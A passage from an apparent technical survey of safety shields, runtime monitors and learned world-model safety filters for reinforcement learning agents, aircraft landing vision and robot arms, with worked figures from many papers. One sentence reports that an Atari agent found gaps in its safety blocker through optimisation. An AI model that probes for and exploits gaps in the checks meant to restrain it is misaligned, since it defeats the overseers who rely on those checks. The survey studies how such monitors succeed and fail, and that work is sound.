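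Such a shield would have closed the Road Runner gap after one death, but only for that exact screen. The method needs a limited number of distinct states and feedback that identifies the action at fault, even if the agent took that action long before the accident. A network trained on the table could recognise similar mistakes, but Shperberg and colleagues warn that it could also let the agent repeat mistakes it has already made.

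Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, instead build a model from the agent's experience and compute a shield from that model, much as engineers did for the water tank. Their algorithm records the outcomes of action sequences and merges situations that seem to behave alike. The shield can then block an action that the agent has never tried in its current situation, if that action led to trouble in a situation the algorithm considers equivalent. A wrong merger can cause false alarms, so the algorithm merges two situations only after a long stretch of matching behaviour.

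If the model has no data on an action, the shield permits it, since blocking everything unknown would prevent the agent from learning. The robust shields described earlier do the opposite. Permitting unknown actions means the shield can miss dangers that neither it nor the agent has data on. In a car-racing simulation, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77%. In a grid world with a second robot that moved randomly, it reduced them by only about 20%, from roughly 7,000 to 5,600. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the data are rich enough to yield a correct model. They also point out that the shield's blocking may keep the agent from ever collecting such data, as the human overseer's blocking did in Space Invaders. However, safety in the limit requires data only on the actions the shield still permits.

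Recent results on learned shields still come mostly from simulations that suit the method. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025 workshop paper) presents a shield for teams of agents that learns from their stored experience which actions cause collisions. In a grid world and a cooking game, collisions per episode fell to zero during training, but the agents had to collide before the shield could learn. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state and that a safe action always exists. The second assumption fails for a car already going too fast to stop.

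Melcer and colleagues also report a problem when a shield corrects a miss late in training. By then, an agent may give its most likely action 10²⁰⁰ times the probability of the next. If the shield then learns that this action is unsafe and removes it, the agent has to choose among actions to which it had given almost no probability, and the resulting updates can be large enough to cause numerical errors. The researchers prevent this by limiting how strongly the agent can prefer one action over the others.

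## Monitors for a vision system: automatic landing under degraded images

The Atari blocker received the same screen images as the agent but had its own network. Some monitors share more with the agent because they use the internal values of the network they guard. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for automatic landing. One uses the network's internal values, another shares only the camera and training data with the network, and the third uses neither the camera nor the network.

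### Finding the runway

A landing aircraft can work out its position from where the runway appears in a camera image, but a neural network first has to draw a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues used a small version of YOLOv5, a common object detector, and trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. This network doesn't choose actions, so a monitor here has to block wrong boxes that the rest of the landing system would otherwise rely on.

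The three monitors read different things:

- The conditions monitor checks the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions for which engineers designed the system. It reads the aircraft's position and orientation, which a real aircraft would get from satellite navigation and motion sensors. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or banks by more than 10 degrees.
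- The OOD monitor reads the image but nothing from the network. It computes four properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. If any of them would be extreme for a training image, it rejects the image.
- The model-scope monitor reads the network's last layer before the output. A model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. The researchers recorded the layer's values for correct detections, sorted them into groups and noted the range of values in each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all of these ranges. It therefore depends on almost everything the network computes.

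### Scoring a monitor on the network's errors

To compare the monitors, Dario and colleagues adapted the three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* to single images. For n images:

safety gain = (wrong predictions rejected) / n
residual hazard = (wrong predictions accepted) / n
availability cost = (correct predictions rejected) / n

Suppose the network gets 20 of 100 images wrong, and the monitor rejects 4 of those 20 and 7 of the other 80. The safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard is 0.16 and the availability cost is 0.07. The conditional miss rate is the residual hazard divided by the sum of the residual hazard and the safety gain. It is 80% here, because the monitor misses 16 of the network's 20 errors.

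All of these depend on which images this particular network gets wrong. Researchers often test instead how well a monitor separates unusual images from ones like the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain that this is misleading because a network may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. In their example, brightening photographs by a factor of two lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

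Guérin and colleagues also used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector on 27 sets of unusual images and two network designs. In the most favourable group, the unusual images showed things the network had no category for, so all its answers to them were wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because it accepted all the errors on ordinary images. Conversely, in *REDACT* (2026), a detector of corrupted depth images did no better than chance on one kind of noise, but the walking robot that used it coped with that noise anyway.

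A monitor can also inherit errors from the network's training data. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. If engineers use all 50,000 as examples of normal operation, the monitor learns to treat those 127 errors as normal. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work. Dario and colleagues did the same when they fitted their model-scope monitor.

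### Results on clean images

Dario and colleagues tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the network got about 20% of the images wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
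|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors' separate safety gains add up to 0.127, and together they achieved about three quarters of that. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The monitors indeed overlap only slightly more than they would by chance, since three monitors that caught errors independently at these rates would have gained 0.102.

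But monitors that reject images at random would complement each other too. A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would have a safety gain of 0.040 and an availability cost of 0.160, about the same as the conditions monitor and the OOD monitor. Only the model-scope monitor clearly rejected wrong predictions at a higher rate than correct ones. The network was wrong on 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor. The model-scope monitor alone achieved the same 18% with about a fifth of the availability cost.

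The combination therefore halves the hazard largely by using fewer images. That is worthwhile if the aircraft can land safely without the rest, which a test on single images can't show. Engineers can also verify and certify the conditions monitor, a simple rule about position and bank angle, which is an advantage these figures don't measure. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

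### Results on degraded images

In a second test, the researchers degraded the same images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the conditions monitor could not detect the degradation, and they tested only the other two monitors. Each cell below gives the percentages for light, medium and heavy corruption, again calculated from the published rates.

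| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | OOD monitor: wrong rejected | OOD monitor: correct rejected | Model-scope monitor: wrong rejected | Model-scope monitor: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28 / 45 / 61 | 85 / 99 / 100 | 80 / 98 / 100 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 12 / 16 / 25 |
| Defocus blur | 25 / 42 / 62 | 30 / 100 / 100 | 35 / 100 / 100 | 22 / 22 / 21 | 11 / 20 / 40 |
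| Fog | 24 / 26 / 29 | 37 / 76 / 96 | 41 / 79 / 94 | 21 / 22 / 27 | 10 / 12 / 13 |
| Frosted blur | 27 / 39 / 41 | 19 / 16 / 70 | 20 / 22 / 73 | 18 / 16 / 20 | 13 / 18 / 18 |
| Gaussian noise | 32 / 60 / 82 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 12 / 6 / 6 | 17 / 37 / 46 |

The OOD monitor reduced residual hazard to zero in six of the 15 conditions, but it did so by rejecting practically every image. In heavy fog, it rejected about 95% of the images even though the network was still right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare. The monitor detects bad conditions, but within any one condition it rejected correct and wrong predictions at almost the same rate.

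The OOD monitor also has a blind spot. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor missed more than four in five of those errors. Presumably this blur hides the runway's outline without changing the four measured properties much.

The model-scope monitor lost most of its usefulness when images were corrupted. Dario and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. In the calculated figures, the monitor still caught roughly as large a share of the errors under four of the five corruptions as on clean images, but there were more errors to catch, and in most cases it rejected more of the correct predictions. With Gaussian noise, it also caught a smaller share of the errors. At the heaviest noise level, it rejected 46% of the correct predictions and only 6% of the wrong ones, which is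 far worse than rejecting predictions at random.

One possible reason is that this monitor checks only the boxes that the network proposes. If noise hides the runway and the network proposes no box, the monitor has no values to check, but a correct box in a noisy image may have unusual values. Heavy noise raised both factors in the identity from the first section. The network's error rate rose from 20% to 82% and the monitor's conditional miss rate from 80% to 94%, so the share of images with an undetected error rose from 16% to 77%.

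Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the OOD monitor first and using the model-scope monitor for finer decisions about the remaining images. A monitor can also check the network's output against information the network did not supply. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests whether a network's predicted runway points fit together geometrically. The test clearly separated normal predictions from artificial ones that placed one end of the runway 184 metres too far forward. This kind of check can't catch an error that shifts all the points consistently, as if the aircraft were somewhere else.

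### Reading a robot policy's activations

A robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements produces no intermediate output, like the runway box, for a monitor to check. A monitor can instead read the policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an action. Mahato and Ren (2026) did this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* with OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy, on five simulated household tasks.

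The researchers changed only the image that the policy received and ran 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. The researchers recorded one layer's activations at each step and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to these activations to identify the last steps before a failure. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen pre-failure step higher than a randomly chosen other step, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

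The best probe scored 0.972 on failed episodes with the black rectangle. A monitor that compared the policy's actions on slightly altered copies of the same image scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe's score dropped to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of adding the rectangle and did not refit the probe. A third alteration, to the colours, caused no failures, which is odd because the policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images.

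Mahato and Ren warn against reading the 0.972 as a prediction of failure, for several reasons:

- The probe's training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test episodes were not independent.
- A program assigned the failure times afterwards by rough rules, and nobody checked them. If an episode eventually succeeded, the program deleted any failure it had noted, so the labels depend on the outcome.
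- Failures tend to come late in an episode. A probe that only recognised how far the task had progressed could also rank those steps highly.

The probe also raised too many alarms. With its threshold set on episodes with unaltered images, it started 3.32 warnings per episode on those same images. Warnings covered only 2.6% of the steps, but each episode has several hundred steps. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often fails on unaltered images too.

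A good ranking also doesn't show that stopping the robot would have helped. The task may already be beyond recovery when the probe reacts, and any intervention changes what happens next. In exploratory runs where the robot paused at each warning, the same probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815. Mahato and Ren did not test a fallback that could recover the task. *Dual Stress* (2026) went further with a monitor for a navigation controller, where braking when the alarm went off avoided 82 of 85 collisions. But it has not yet compared this with braking equally hard at other times, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing.

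### Informative signals that shift can distort

Activations can reveal an error before it appears in the robot's movements, and reading them takes almost no extra computation because the policy computes them anyway. But they also describe the scene, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that probes therefore learn what the training tasks looked like. On the first quarter of each episode with OpenVLA, a probe on the activations scored an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.68 on new ones. Their own detector, which uses only the size of the robot's planned movements and how abruptly they change, scored 0.76 and 0.74. Mahato and Ren's action-based monitor was useless, but it measured a different property of the actions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

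Results for two simulated robots closing a box in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also partly favour monitoring actions. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts. A monitor that compared the policy's image encoder output with that from earlier successful runs rejected all of these successes. A monitor that checked whether successive action plans agreed accepted 93% of them and caught 99% of the failures. But it caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly failed by confidently pursuing a wrong plan, because successive plans can agree and still be wrong.

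A monitor that relies on a system's own explanations can fail in a similar way. *Lost in Fog* (2026) treated changes in a driving model's written explanations as a sign that its planned path had gone wrong. Under severe sensor noise, this caught only 63% of the cases, because the model kept producing fluent explanations while its path deteriorated. The method also needs a clean copy of each image for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have.

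Better calibration helps, but the monitor still depends on familiar conditions. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set limits on false alarms and misses for a probe on a policy's activations. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came before it. Whenever their method could certify a threshold, both limits held on the kinds of task used for calibration. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the runs with a certified threshold, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

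It therefore makes sense to pair an internal signal with a check that fails for other reasons. *Dual Stress* combines a signal from inside the controller with a geometric check on the surroundings. The two were largely redundant under mild disturbances. When heavy sensor corruption weakened the internal signal, the geometric check caught many more of the collisions that the signal missed.

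## A safety filter that relies on a learned world model: block plucking and Jenga

The landing monitors judged single images. A veto over actions also requires predicting what an action will lead to. Engineers could write down a model to do this for the water tank and the F-16. Such a model is hard to write for an open bag of sweets, even though anyone can see a spill in a photograph.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces a handwritten model with a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded runs to predict what follows from an action. The resulting "latent safety filter" passes an action if a safe continuation exists and otherwise applies a fallback, as other safety filters do, but it does all its reasoning in the world model's latents.

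### Computing safety from predicted futures

The filter has three learned parts. An encoder turns the camera images into a latent z. The latent dynamics take z and an action a and predict the next latent z′. Repeating this step, which researchers call "imagination", predicts further ahead without moving the robot. A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on human-labelled images, outputs a positive number if the scene looks safe and a negative one if the failure is already visible.

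Like the aircraft monitors, the filter has to act while it can still prevent the failure. It therefore needs a second quantity, the safety value V, which satisfies a Bellman equation, meaning that it defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

E averages V over the next latents that are possible under the dynamics, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. The minimum then takes the lower of that average and the current ℓ. V therefore measures the worst moment of the best available future, and later success can't make up for a failure. Suppose a block is still upright, with ℓ = 1, but every action leads to a state with V = −1. Then the current V is also −1. If one action led to a state with V = 0.6, the current V would be 0.6.

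Control engineers call this kind of analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A negative V marks a state from which failure is unavoidable, like the dangerous states of the water tank. An algorithm could check all of the tank's states, but a latent can consist of hundreds of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximated V by reinforcement learning on predicted futures. To make the learning converge, they used a slightly different equation,

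V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] },

with γ just below 1. The same training produces the fallback, a policy that chooses the action with the highest V.

At each step, the filter predicts the latent z′ that the agent's proposal would lead to. If V(z′) exceeds a small margin δ, the proposal passes; otherwise, the fallback acts.

In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked over two blocks while reaching for a third. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 starts, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of successful runs from 64% to 80%. With a safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, using the same world model, blocks fell in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22%, but then 70% of runs ended without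 the arm lifting its block.

On a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues tested a policy that tended to lift an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two of the three varieties of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar, while the latent dynamics had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include some failures.

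### The car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows what can happen when a world model's training data lack examples of a failure. A toy car drives at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. In the training data, the car never enters the rectangle. When the researchers gave the world model a sequence of actions that leads into the rectangle, its next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction gives the unsafe action a high safety value and allows it.

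Hansen and Wang, in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), call output a hallucination when it looks plausible but no longer matches reality. They note that the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder that draws the images can each cause one, and that later stages amplify an early error. Here the individual image of the car is ordinary, but the jump is impossible. *MEND* (2026) judges a predicted latent by whether the environment's true dynamics allow it from the current state, so an ordinary scene can still be a hallucination.

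A wrong model also defeated the water tank's shield, but the learned filter's fallback adds another problem by searching for the action with the highest V. If V is too high for an unfamiliar action, the fallback may choose that action. The Atari agent found gaps in its blocker through the same kind of optimisation, but here the optimiser is part of the safety system.

### Treating ignorance as failure

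Seo and colleagues' fix, called UNISafe, measures the world model's uncertainty about a step and counts the step as a failure if the uncertainty is too high. They train an ensemble of five or ten small networks that start from different random weights and all learn to predict the next latent. The networks' predictions end up similar where there is plenty of training data but can differ where there is little.

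Each network predicts a probability distribution, since even a well-understood action can have several outcomes. The measure of disagreement is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each makes a narrow prediction but the predictions lie far apart, their average is much more spread out than any one of them, and u is large. The measure thus separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness.

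The detector also has to assess the current latent together with the action. In the toy example, the latent after the jump looks familiar, so a detector that examined only that latent would not flag it. In a test with the toy car, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe when it used a detector of this kind, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

UNISafe then replaces the classifier's output in the Bellman equation with

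min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ a positive constant. The second term turns negative when u exceeds ε, just as ℓ does when a block falls. Because this happens inside the equation for V, the filter steers away early from situations in which every continuation would be unfamiliar. If even the fallback's action has too high a u, the robot halts and asks for a person. In the Jenga experiments below, a block in a new colour caused no halt, while images that differed greatly from the training data did.

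### What conformal prediction guarantees

The filter depends heavily on ε. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a list of past scores into a limit for future ones. Suppose nine runs under familiar conditions had these disagreement scores:

0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.42

We want no more than 20% of familiar runs to cause an alarm. For N scores and a permitted false alarm rate α, we sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounding up. With nine scores and α = 0.2, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.31. A tenth run from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the ten scores. It exceeds 0.31 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

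This works for any score and any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the ten runs carries no information.

For block plucking, Seo and colleagues chose ε using 100 runs held out of training. They scored each run by the level that 5% of its steps exceeded, then set ε to the 96th smallest score. A new familiar run then has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps flagged. If they had scored each run by its maximum, a few noisy readings would have raised ε and made the filter miss more.

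This calculation uses no examples of hazards, so its guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not misses. If a new hazard produced a disagreement of 0.2 in the example with nine runs, the filter would not flag it, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee would hold even if we replaced the ensemble with a random number generator. To limit misses in the same way, engineers need examples of the faults they want to catch. The calibrated monitor in the first section got its limit from such examples, but engineers have none for hazards that nobody has recorded.

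In the toy car experiment, Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 1,000 safe runs, so every failure was new to it, and compared its verdicts with the exact solution. The filter classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe with the calibrated ε, and 56% with ε raised by 0.3. The higher threshold also satisfies the conformal guarantee, since it flags even fewer familiar steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure a low miss rate, and the 5% is an experimental result for this ensemble and this car that may not hold for other systems.

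### Block plucking

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning and used 3,000 of its runs, some safe and some unsafe, to train the world model. They tested this policy from 1,000 random starting positions. They also tested a second policy, trained to imitate 200 safe runs.

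| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Imitation | Plain latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9.3% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 37.6% |

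For the first policy, the plain filter prevented about a quarter of the failures and UNISafe about half. Compared with the plain filter, UNISafe reduced failures by 10 percentage points, increased successes by 4 points and unfinished runs by 7, and intervened about five times as often. UNISafe is the better choice if an unfinished run only wastes time, but one run in five still failed with it.

The plain filter made outcomes worse with the imitation policy. This is important because the main attraction of such a filter is that it should work with any agent. The world model had learned from the other policy's behaviour, and in runs without a filter, its average loss was about 50% higher with the imitation policy. Most likely, this policy took the robot into situations the world model predicted badly, and the fallback chose harmful actions there. The conditional miss rate doesn't count such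 harm because the fallback causes it.

UNISafe reduced the imitation policy's failures to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. When the researchers varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, the imitation policy failed in 58% of runs without a filter, 62% with the plain filter and 31% with UNISafe.

How much the ensemble helps depends on what is missing from the training data. In another experiment with the toy car, Seo and colleagues kept 1,000 safe runs and varied the number of random runs, some of which included failures. With no random runs, the plain filter did no better than chance. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 50%, compared with 84% for UNISafe. With 50 random runs, the plain filter reached 84% and UNISafe 93%, and with 500, both reached 97%.

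### Jenga

Seo and colleagues then had a real robot arm pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They trained the world model on 720 runs: 480 successes, 90 failures, and 150 runs of random movements that didn't touch the tower. The runs therefore didn't include most of the ways a tower can collapse.

To compare the filters, the researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, with one filter or the other switched on. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. They had given the plain filter a more cautious margin, 0.2 instead of 0.05, because its safety values were too high.

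This is strong evidence that the plain filter overlooked dangers that the ensemble detected. But the replays contained only failures, so we can't tell from them how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player. A person controlling the arm could still do the careful tilting that the game requires, though. Unlike an agent or a person, a recording also doesn't react to the filter. The blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement, and Seo and colleagues say that UNISafe can't reliably filter actions on a very different tower, although it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar and halt.

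### What the ensemble shares with the world model

The ensemble learns from the same recorded runs as the world model and predicts latents from the same encoder, so its members can agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the step counts as familiar, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found one way this can happen when they tested the type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, they tended to drift back towards latents that were common in training. The ensemble's disagreement then fell, even though the predictions had moved away from what the real system would do. The ensemble still detected individual unfamiliar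 steps, which is what UNISafe uses it for. But if a predicted future passes such a step without an alarm, the later steps may look trustworthy. Berger and colleagues caution that their pictures of this drift are observations, not definitive findings.

UNISafe also averages over random outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 nine times out of ten and to one with V = −1 otherwise. The expected value is 0.8, so the filter passes the action despite the one-in-ten chance of failure. The disagreement score doesn't help, because the networks may all predict the same odds. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, where the same motion can flip the egg if there is less oil than usual. Its filter assumes the worst next latent within a set of plausible ones and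 uses conformal prediction to calibrate the size of the set. In hardware tests, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The set is built around the learned model's predictions, so it helps with outcomes the model predicts as possible and less with those it predicts wrongly altogether.

Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed such a case in *When World Models Lie*. A simulated car learned to drive on normal ground and then entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's training data covered these positions well, and nothing in its inputs reflected the change, so its members all wrongly predicted the speed for normal ground. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

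### Caution that grows with observed errors

The level in the repaired water tank rose by more than the model allowed, but its shield didn't use that mismatch. Cao and Bansal's filter does use this kind of information. At every step, it measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent it predicted and the one the encoder produces from the new image. The filter then uses the lowest V within a radius around its next prediction. If the predicted latent has V = 0.6 and the lowest value within the radius is 0.5, the action passes. If recent errors have widened the radius until it includes a latent with V = −0.1, the fallback takes over.

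The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Ordinary conformal prediction fixes its threshold in advance and relies on exchangeability, which fails when the ground becomes slippery. The adaptive form changes the permitted rate α_t after each step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last error was larger than the radius and 0 if it wasn't, α is the target rate of such errors, and λ is the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each error larger than the radius lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the radius, and every other step raises α_t by 0.01, which lets the radius shrink. These changes cancel out when the error exceeds the radius on one step in five, and over a long run the rate approaches that target regardless of what produces the errors.

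*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. This matters for a veto because the errors that exceed the radius may all fall in the two seconds when the veto is needed. Cao and Bansal also use calibration runs to cap the radius, so that the filter does not consider meaningless latents. For this capped version, they prove a limit on the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings and a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The limit covers only prediction errors, and they state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

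The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately and the fallback steered the car past the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also compared four filters in 480 replays on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the recorded motion jerked the tomato out suddenly, both their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. When the filters received images that were ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

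Another of the four shows how a filter's check on itself can fail. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also uses adaptive conformal inference, but in Cao and Bansal's tests its filter adapted to the gap between the learned V and the target used to train it. Both come from the same world model, and they remained consistent with each other when the car reached the slippery zone, so the filter didn't become more cautious for several steps.

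Cao and Bansal compared safety filters on a simulated task in which a robot arm places a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate because it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Their own filter failed somewhat more often but completed the task more often than any of the others.

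Comparing predictions with new images gives the filter evidence from outside the world model's training data, which the ensemble never had. But the images still pass through the same encoder, and if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes, the prediction error can be zero in both. The filter also still uses the V it learned from the flawed dynamics, though more cautiously, and it can't react until it detects a wrong prediction. The car had several steps between the edge of the slippery zone and the obstacle, but a Jenga tower may fall on the first step the model gets wrong.

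## A planner and a safety filter that share one encoder: visual navigation

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* examines how much worse a filter performs when its encoder gives safe and unsafe states the same latent. In the test, a ball has to reach a goal in a simulated U-shaped maze with an obstacle in a random cell.

The encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. A planner tries out action sequences in the world model and picks one that should bring the ball close to the goal. Each action consists of five pushes. A filter checks every proposed action, and if it refuses one, the ball brakes instead. An action is a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the obstacle during the pushes or the braking after them. The obstacle appears only in the images, so a planner and a filter that both read the encoder's latent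 can account for the obstacle only if the latent represents it.

### One latent, one verdict

Let g stand for the sensors, which turn the true state x into an observation, and E for the encoder, which turns the observation into the latent z = E(g(x)). A latent filter is a function r(z, u) of the latent and the proposed action u. Suppose u is safe in state x and a hazard in state x′. The proof takes two lines:

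1. If E(g(x)) = E(g(x′)) = z, the filter returns r(z, u) in both states.
2. Since the correct verdicts differ, the filter is wrong in one of them.

The proof holds for any r, including a safety value, a harm classifier and an ensemble that measures disagreement about the next latent. A latent's fiber is the set of all states that share that latent. The fiber is contaminated for u if u is safe in some of those states and hazardous in others.

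Two states x and x′ can share a fiber for two reasons. If g(x) = g(x′), the sensors recorded the same thing in both states, so any encoder maps them to the same latent. Only another sensor can distinguish them, as with the aircraft altimeters. If g(x) and g(x′) differ, the encoder discarded the difference, and a second encoder that reads the same observation could keep it. The obstacle in the maze is an example of the second case, because the camera records it.

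In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied the first kind on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C, a temperature that is hard to judge from a colour image. A filter with only a colour camera lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan in all 20.

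Kim and colleagues also trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the encoded colour images contained no more information about overheating than before. It acted earlier than the two-camera filter, and at more variable temperatures. Apparently, the fallback had learned from the extra training that lifting the pan helps, but the filter still couldn't detect when lifting was necessary.

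In a simulated version, a vehicle heated up on a hot spot but looked burnt in the colour image only after it had left. The colour images did not show the heat, so the fallback trained on them learned to stay on the hot spot, where the vehicle overheated without ever looking burnt.

### Why an encoder drops an obstacle

A world model's encoder learns to produce latents whose successors are easy to predict, but these latents can omit information that matters. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that, for linear systems, training can reach its optimum even if the encoder discards every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it. The usual safeguard, which keeps the encoder from mapping all images to one latent, doesn't prevent that loss.

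Toso and colleagues add a second objective, which requires that another network can reconstruct the actions in a sequence from its first and last latents. In their linear analysis, this forces the encoder to keep information about everything that actions can influence over the length of the sequence. The maze experiment used their world model, but the ball can't move the obstacle, so the second objective gives the encoder no direct reason to keep information about the obstacle. Collisions do make the ball's path depend on the obstacle, but evidently that wasn't enough to make the encoder keep this information.

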